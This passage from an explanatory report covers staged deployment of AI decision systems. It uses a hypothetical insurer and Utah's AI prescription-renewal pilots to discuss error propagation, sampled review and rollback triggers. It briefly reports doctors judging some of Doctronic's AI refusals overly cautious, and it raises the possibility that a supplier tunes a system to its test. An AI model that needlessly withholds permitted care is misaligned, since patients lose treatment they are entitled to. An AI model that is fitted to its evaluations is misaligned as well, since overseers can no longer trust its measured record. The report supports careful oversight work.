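Errors reaching payment more than double, even though the system extracts data as accurately as before. Any mistakes the system makes about the policy would add to these. To keep the rate reaching payment at 0.4% without making the system better at catching errors, the insurer would have to cut extraction errors from 1.2% to about 0.5%.

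The system may be poor at checking its own work. If it reads a handwritten 7 as a 1 during extraction, it could easily make the same mistake when it rereads the invoice. A handler also makes mistakes, but probably different ones.

Errors can become harder to find as later stages build on them. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, tested a chain of four AI agents that extracted figures from company accounts, analysed them, wrote a report and reviewed it. They inserted 346 wrong numbers after extraction. GPT-4o, looking for suspicious claims without the source documents, flagged 72.0% of the errors right after extraction but only 50.9% in the final report. By then, the agents had turned a wrong cost into a percentage increase and used that to help explain the company's performance.

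Something similar would happen to a wrong date of loss at the insurer. A person can compare the date on the form with the plumber's invoice, but in a letter that refuses the claim because the policy had expired, the same date looks like a good reason for the decision. Checking the final output may therefore catch fewer errors than the chaining model assumes.

Singh and Pawar also compared different places to put an automatic check that matched numbers against reference figures.

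| Where the check took place | Inserted errors that survived |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 60.7% |
| After the final stage | 58.4% |
| At every hand-off | 16.2% |

The comparison exaggerates the advantage of early checks, because the final check could detect errors but not correct them. The researchers also used older, mostly small models and inserted numerical errors themselves. Still, a check at the first hand-off caught 75.4% of the errors, almost as many as the checks at all three hand-offs caught together (76.9%).

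In about a third of the cases examined, the check removed the wrong number but the next agent didn't use the correct one, which left a gap in the report. If the insurer adds automatic checks, it should also confirm that the coverage stage receives the corrected value.

Simple automatic checks could replace part of what handlers do. A program can confirm that the sums on the form add up to the invoice total, that the date of loss comes before the date of the claim, and that the form, documents and policy belong to the same customer. Jiang and colleagues tested their radiotherapy system with mismatched patient, treatment or plan identifiers in 360 runs. Automatic checks stopped all of these requests, but 343 went through when they turned the checks off. If similar checks caught half the errors that the insurer's coverage system missed, errors reaching payment would fall from 0.9% to 0.45%,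 close to the current rate. The checks wouldn't catch a plausible but wrong cause of loss.

### Finding the stage that failed

An end-to-end test runs several stages together and scores the final output. The insurer would give the system a set of original claim documents, let it fill in the forms and decide coverage without corrections, and compare its decisions with the panel's. The insurer should set a separate acceptance threshold for this test.

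An end-to-end test shows how often the process fails but not where. In *AgentEval*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) compared ways of finding faults in AI workflows for customer service, data analysis and document processing. Checking only the final output identified 41% of the steps that human experts had marked as failures. Checking each step and taking account of which steps depended on it identified 89%. The 41% is low partly because final checks exclude earlier steps, and some of the failures they missed may have done no harm.

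Guo and colleagues also found that 63% of step failures came from an earlier step. A team that starts by fixing the stage with the most failures could therefore end up repairing a stage that was only passing on errors from an earlier one. These results come from 2025 and older models, so the exact share may have changed.

The insurer could locate failures as follows.

1. **Record every stage.** Staff keep the documents, the form, the policy wording and the decision for each test claim, along with the version of the system. They also record checks that didn't run. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes an audit that reported no problems because it counted only checks that had failed and ignored those that had crashed.

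2. **Score each stage without correcting it.** *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, tests the code after each stage and again at the end. It doesn't tell the agent about failures, and the next stage starts from whatever the agent has produced. Doing the same with claims shows what happens when nobody steps in. It also finds decisions that are right only by luck, such as a correct refusal based on the wrong date.

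3. **Trace each wrong decision back to the earliest mistake that nothing later corrected.** *Embodied First Exam* (2026), which tests agents on physical tasks such as carrying milk, uses this rule unless something irreversible happens first, such as a fall. If the system enters the wrong date but corrects it from the invoice while deciding coverage, the date isn't the cause of a later error. Staff may have to go back a long way. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs and found a median of five recorded hand-offs between the first fault and its visible effect.

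4. **Replace the suspected output with a gold input and run the later stages again.** If the decision becomes correct, the suspected stage was probably responsible. Guo and colleagues did this for 30 failures, and the results supported their diagnosis in 26. An AI system can give different answers to the same claim, so the insurer should repeat both versions several times before drawing a conclusion.

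5. **Compare each stage's error rate in the joined test with its rate alone.** If extraction errors rise from 1.2% to 3% once the system also decides coverage, the way the insurer has joined the stages is probably at fault. Correcting individual forms wouldn't fix that.

Gold inputs need checking too. Horstmann and colleagues noticed that agents kept failing on certain videos and found that the supposedly correct answers had flipped coordinates. If several systems disagree with the same gold form, someone should check the documents again.

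Ordinary samples contain too few faulty forms to measure how well the coverage stage handles them, so the insurer can deliberately put errors into correct forms. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) used a similar method to study groups of AI agents that answered questions together. They measured how each agent's output changed when its input contained an error, then combined these measurements to predict the effect on the final answer. Their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured effects, compared with 0.47 for a statistical model that didn't follow errors from agent to agent. The method can therefore identify which arrangements are most vulnerable, but it can't predict how many errors will get through.

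The inserted errors should resemble real ones, so the insurer could copy the kinds of mistakes found in its 60 faulty forms. Obvious errors would make the system look better at catching mistakes than it is. In Singh and Pawar's experiment, models caught wrong percentages more often than wrong dollar amounts, because many of the altered percentages were implausible.

Suppose the insurer puts one error into each of 200 forms and runs every claim twice, once with the correct form and once with the faulty one. The results below are invented.

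| Decision with the correct form | Decision with the faulty form | Claims | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 120 | The system caught the error, or it didn't affect coverage |
| Right | Wrong | 66 | The error on the form caused the wrong decision |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | The system misjudged coverage |
| Wrong | Right | 4 | Two mistakes cancelled out, or the system's answers varied |

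The system gets 7% of these claims wrong with correct forms and 38% wrong with faulty ones. Only 1.2% of ordinary forms are faulty, so this increase of 31 percentage points would add about 37 wrong coverage decisions per 10,000 claims. Other errors on the forms would change the amount paid but not the coverage decision.

For the 66 claims in the second row, retraining the system on policy wording would do little good. The insurer would do better to improve extraction or check the forms before the coverage stage uses them. It should then run the end-to-end test again on fresh claims, since fixing one fault may reveal another. In 26 of the 95 failed runs in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a second, independent fault also contributed.

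## Extending in steps and withdrawing when needed

A limited release can show the hypothetical insurer what happens once people act on the system's decisions, which a shadow run can't. The insurer gives the system real authority over a small share of claims and watches how handlers and customers respond. If something goes wrong, it affects few people, and the insurer can quickly take the authority back.

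Giving a system real authority also makes some of its results harder to judge. Salako and Muhammad point out that if a car's safety monitor makes the car brake and no accident follows, that doesn't show that braking was necessary. Similarly, once the insurer's system has refused a water-damage claim, nobody has a reason to inspect the pipe, so evidence that the refusal was wrong may never appear. The insurer can still send an inspector to check a few randomly chosen refusals. It can also randomly assign eligible claims to the system or to handlers, then compare appeals between the two groups.

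### Four steps of authority

Suppose the invented insurer leaves claims for gradual damage to its handlers, and the system passes its tests on the remaining claims. The insurer could then extend the system's authority in four steps. The figures show one possible plan.

| Step | Evidence needed to reach it | Share reviewed | Trigger for moving back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The system suggests and a handler decides | Passes the coverage test, the end-to-end test and the shadow run | All, before the decision | 10 wrong drafts in 200 |
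| 2. The system's decision takes effect after a handler approves it | At most 9 wrong drafts in 311 claims | All, before the decision takes effect | 10 wrong decisions in 200, or handlers approve over a tenth of planted errors |
| 3. The system acts and staff review a sample | At most 9 wrong decisions in 311 new claims | All in the first month, then 20%, within a week | 10 wrong decisions in 200 reviewed, or one serious error |
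| 4. The system acts alone on defined types of claim | No wrong decisions in 299 reviewed claims of that type | 5% a month as an audit, and every appeal | The same as step 3, applied to each type |

The results required for steps 2 and 3 support an error rate of at most 5%, and the result for step 4 supports a rate of at most 1%, according to the sample-size formula used in testing. The insurer should count the system's decisions as they stood before handlers corrected them, because handlers will no longer make those corrections at later steps.

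The insurer tests whether the handlers' approval is a real check by adding some deliberately wrong decisions to their queue and counting how many they reject. It cancels the wrong decisions they miss before those take effect.

Few types of claim will reach step 4. Even a system with an error rate of 0.2% has a 45% chance of getting at least one of 299 claims wrong. Claims on expired policies might qualify, while storm damage claims might stay at step 3 permanently. A new type of claim should start at step 1, however well the system handles the others.

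### Why small early steps limit the risk

Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo and Lorenzo Strigini worked out the mathematics of gradual release for self-driving cars, an approach that Salako and Muhammad call "confidence bootstrapping". A company first uses the system very little. If the system runs without a failure, that justifies more confidence about the next period, when the company can use it more. Bishop and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference to calculate a lower limit on the chance that each period will pass without a failure.

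A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose the invented insurer worries that the system could apply one customer's policy to another customer's claim. It has built identity checks to prevent this and is 90% confident that they make it impossible. Let θ be that confidence, and let q be the chance of the failure on each claim if the checks don't work. After n claims without the failure, the chance of at least one in the next m claims is

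(1 − θ) × ((1 − q)^n − (1 − q)^(n + m)) / (θ + (1 − θ) × (1 − q)^n).

The insurer doesn't know q, so it uses the value that makes this chance highest. A tiny q would make the failure unlikely in the next period too, and a large q would probably have caused a failure already, so the worst value lies in between.

| Size of the next period | Highest chance of a failure in it |
|---|---|
| Any size, with no claims handled yet | 10% |
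| Nine times the claims handled so far | 7.1% |
| As many claims as so far | 2.6% |
| A tenth of the claims so far | 0.4% |

After 100 claims without the failure, the insurer could therefore let the system decide another 100 with at most a 2.6% chance of seeing the failure. It could then double the total to 400 and later to 800, with the same maximum chance at each step. Going straight from 100 claims to 1,000 would raise the maximum to 7.1%. The insurer has no earlier results to rely on for the first claims, so it keeps their number small to limit how many customers a failure could affect.

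The starting confidence of 90% has to come from evidence about the identity checks, because the calculation assumes it. This version of the calculation also works only for kinds of failure that the system might never produce. The insurer already knows that the system makes ordinary coverage mistakes, so it has to measure how often those occur.

The calculation assumes that q stays the same, which requires the same system to handle the same mix of claims under the same conditions. Salako and Muhammad make a similar assumption in their model and describe the independence of successive cases as approximate at best. Four hundred claims from a mild autumn are weak evidence of how the system will handle frozen-pipe claims in January. The insurer also has to detect every failure, because an undetected failure is counted as a success.

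These assumptions conflict with the natural caution of starting with easy cases. If an insurer gives the system its easiest claims first and adds harder ones later, the mix of claims changes, so the early record doesn't justify the next step. The insurer can avoid this by first defining the types of claim the system will handle, then giving it a small random share of them.

### Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals

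Utah is extending an AI system's authority in steps. In a pilot that began in January 2026, Doctronic, a health technology company, uses AI to renew prescriptions that a licensed clinician has written. Patients prove their identity, photograph the label on their medicine and answer questions about side effects, other medicines and recent illness. The AI then recommends a renewal or passes the case to a doctor. It can't start a treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Pharmacists can see which renewals came from the AI and can refer any of them to a doctor.

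Utah has since approved other pilots. The Utah Department of Commerce describes one with Legion, whose AI renews psychiatric medicines. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) describes one with Nolla Health, whose AI writes first prescriptions for acne creams and gels. Like the earlier pilot, both reduce review in stages.

| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
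|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors review before issue | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Doctors review afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Next 400 patients |
| Later review | 5–10% a month | Random monthly sample | At least 10% a month |
| Agreement with doctors needed to move on | No figure set | Over 98%, then over 99% | No figure reported |

The Doctronic column comes from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. The agreement requires review before issue only for the first 250 patients in total, and Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes the rule the same way. Press reports often give a stricter rule. Axios' *Utah permits nation's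 first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), citing Politico, and Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* both report that doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. Medical Economics (2026) attributes this stricter rule to Doctronic, so the company may be doing more than the agreement requires.

The difference is large because the agreement sorts 192 drugs into nine classes, so reviewing 250 renewals in each would mean 2,250 reviews. If all 250 in one class were free of errors, the sample-size formula would give an error rate of at most about 1.2% at 95% confidence. That limit would apply only to the class doctors had reviewed. A perfect record with blood-pressure tablets would not establish a limit for antidepressants, because renewing them safely depends on different questions.

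Under the agreement's rule, some kinds of drug could get almost no review before renewals are issued. Only five of the 192 drugs are blood thinners. If each patient renewed one drug and all drugs were equally common, about seven of the first 250 patients would renew a blood thinner. Even if all seven renewals were correct, the error rate for blood thinners could plausibly be as high as about 35%.

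Doctronic's record isn't free of disagreements anyway. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months:

- The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations.
- In 97% of the recommended renewals, either the first doctor or a second one found the renewal appropriate.
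- The AI did not recommend renewal in the other 28% of cases. Doctors agreed with 69% of these decisions and called the rest overly cautious.

The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. The 97% figure is also probably too high, because a second doctor looked at a recommendation only when the first had asked for more information, so second opinions could only turn disagreements into agreements. Sending a second doctor some of the cases where the first had agreed would have given a fairer figure.

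A disagreement between the AI and a doctor isn't necessarily an error. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical licensing board, reports that doctors agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. If that is also true of psychiatric renewals, Legion may struggle to reach 98% agreement even with a good system. Its threshold allows at most four disagreements in the first 250 requests, and four would be consistent with a long-run disagreement rate of up to about 3.6%.

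About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with doctors as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. Outside testers found potential weaknesses when users tried to mislead the system. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

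Perrone's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. In October, the Hungarian news site Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported that a doctor still had to approve every recommendation. The results so far therefore come from the second of the insurer's four steps and don't show how renewals would go without a doctor's approval.

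The strongest criticism has come from doctors. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state in April that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and asked for an immediate suspension. Perrone reports that board members were worried about automatically renewing medicines with side effects or interactions, and that none of the five AI specialists overseeing the programme was a doctor. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that each agreement is a "controlled test" and that a doctor reviews every renewal in the first phase. This reply addresses concerns about the present phase better than those about later phases. The state kept the programme, set up a working group with the board and, according to HealthDay, removed two drugs from the list.

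Doctronic's original proposal also relied on success at a different task. It cited a study, co-written by the company's founders, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care consultations. Treating a new complaint is different from deciding whether someone should stay on a blood-pressure drug for another 90 days. Doctronic also hopes to add injectable medicines once the system has proved safe, Fierce Healthcare reports. A record from tablets and creams would not cover problems specific to injections, so injectables would need their own count of reviewed cases.

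### How checking changes with experience

Utah's doctors have to review every renewal for now, but users of coding agents can usually choose how closely to check the agent's work. In Anthropic's 2026 study of Claude Code, new users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with around 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

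One reading is that users have learned which jobs the agent does well and trust it with those, so they stop approving routine steps and save their attention for moments when something looks wrong. The rise in interruptions fits this reading, since people who had stopped paying attention would probably interrupt less.

Alternatively, checking may have become weaker. Users who step in only when something looks wrong miss less obvious mistakes that they would have had a chance to see if they approved each step. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they give the agent harder work. People who were unhappy with the agent are less likely to have reached 750 sessions, so the experienced group may have been more trusting from the start.

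The figures don't show which reading is right, because they measure approvals and interruptions rather than the mistakes that users caught. An insurer can find out by planting errors. If handlers open fewer files after six months but reject as many planted errors as before, they have become more efficient. If they reject fewer, the system in effect has more authority than the insurer decided to give it.

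The coding evidence may also make an insurer too optimistic, because a programmer can watch an agent work for several minutes and stop it halfway, but a coverage decision takes effect all at once. A handler who no longer approves each decision beforehand therefore has no chance to interrupt it.

### What a shrinking sample misses

Staff can correct only the mistakes they see, so reviewing a sample protects customers mainly by showing when something has changed. As the sample shrinks, a change takes longer to detect.

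Suppose the invented insurer's system decides 1,000 claims a month, and its error rate rises from 2% to 8%. The trigger is 10 wrong decisions in a batch of 200 reviewed claims. The chance that a batch sets off the trigger would rise from less than 1% to about 96%. However, the insurer has to wait for 200 reviews.

| Share reviewed | Time to review 200 claims | Wrong decisions by then | Wrong decisions nobody reviewed |
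|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 days | 16 | 0 |
| 20% | 1 month | 80 | 64 |
| 10% | 2 months | 160 | 144 |
| 5% | 4 months | 320 | 304 |

The trigger works equally well in every row, but with 5% review about 300 customers could receive a wrong decision that nobody has reviewed. The table's figures also depend on reviewers recognising every mistake, which is optimistic for cases like the worn seal.

Smaller groups are even harder to monitor. If a fault affects only 20 claims, a 5% sample has a 36% chance of missing all of them. If doctors checked 5% of 1,000 monthly renewals in Utah's third phase, a drug class that made up 2% of those renewals would get about one review a month.

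Utah's second phase may also involve less review than the agreement describes. The agreement requires doctors to review every decision afterward for the next 1,000 patients, but Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will sample 10% of cases. The report may reflect a change, since the state can amend the plan in writing, or it may be mistaken. Sampling 10% would give doctors about a tenth as many chances to find a rare fault.

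The insurer can partly make up for a small sample by always reviewing certain claims, such as expensive refusals and claims under new policy wordings. It should keep these results separate from the random sample, because claims that staff chose for their difficulty would make the overall error rate look higher than it is.

### When to take authority back

A trigger should be specific enough that nobody has to argue about whether it has been met. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, build safety indicators from a measure, a threshold and an amount of use. In their example of aircraft that taxi autonomously, one indicator allows at most one runway overrun in a million taxi operations.

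Such rare accidents give almost no early warning, so Denney and Pai also set indicators for the safeguards that prevent them, such as how often the aircraft fails to switch off a faulty vision system. At the insurer, applying the wrong customer's policy should also be extremely rare, so staff could count how often the identity check fails to run and restore the handler's approval when the count passes a limit.

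Such limits also protect against what Denney and Pai call practical drift. In their example, operators allow an aircraft to stray slightly further from the centreline in good weather so it can clear the runway sooner. Nothing goes wrong, so they relax another safeguard, and the absence of accidents hides the growing risk. An insurer could drift the same way by cutting review from 20% to 10% during a quiet quarter and to 5% in the next. Fewer reviews would also find fewer errors, which could look like a reason to cut again.

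Utah's agreement lets either side end the Doctronic pilot at any time and for any reason, and the company has to report complaints and harm to patients. However, the agreement sets no error rate at which the state must end the pilot. The state has been more specific about when AI can work with less supervision in two newer pilots. According to HealthDay, August AI and Expect Fitness need written approval from regulators before they can reduce human oversight.

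When a trigger is reached, the insurer in the example should return the affected claims to the previous step immediately and investigate afterwards. Waiting for an explanation lets the errors continue, whereas a false alarm takes up some of the handlers' time. The insurer also has to reopen the decisions the system has made since the last batch that met the standard.

Withdrawing the system requires handlers who can still do the work. At 15 minutes each, 1,000 claims a month take about 250 hours. If the insurer has let those handlers go, or they haven't interpreted a policy for two years, it can't withdraw the system without leaving customers waiting. It should keep enough experienced handlers for the largest group of claims that might return to manual handling, and subtract their cost from the expected saving.

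### When an update voids the record

A trigger compares new results with an earlier record, but after an update that record may describe a system that no longer exists. Doctronic's agreement provides for regular updates to the system's guidelines and safety settings, but its review schedule is based on the number of patients and doesn't restart after an update.

Fierce Healthcare reports that Doctronic's Adam Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since doctors had found some of its decisions too cautious. The AI did not recommend renewal for 28% of requests, and doctors found it too cautious in 31% of those cases, or about 9% of all requests. If tuning added exactly those cases, approvals would rise from 72% to about 81% of requests. About one approval in nine would then be of a kind that the old version never approved, and the 91% agreement rate would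 not cover those approvals. Tuning is also unlikely to be so exact, and the system would probably approve some requests that it had rightly held back.

Confidence bootstrapping has the same weakness. After an update, the insurer can keep its count of failure-free claims only if it has good evidence that the new version is no worse. Otherwise, n returns to zero and the limit on the chance of a failure returns to 10%.

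Starting again from the first step after every small correction would be too expensive. The invented insurer could first run the old and new versions on the same stored claims, for which it already has the panel's answers, and examine every decision that changed. Comparing only the error rates could miss a harmful change. If both versions get 15 of 1,000 claims wrong, but the new one makes all its mistakes on house fires, the update has moved the harm to customers with more to lose. The insurer should also keep some claims the supplier has never seen, in case the supplier has adjusted the system to the test.

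If an update changes few decisions and none of the changes is serious, the system could keep its current step while staff review every claim for the first few weeks. If the system gets a new underlying model or new access to records, it should go back to needing a handler's approval. The insurer can apply these rules only if it knows about updates. Its contract should require the supplier to give notice of them and keep the old version available. Staff should also record which version was used for each decision so that results from different versions aren't combined.
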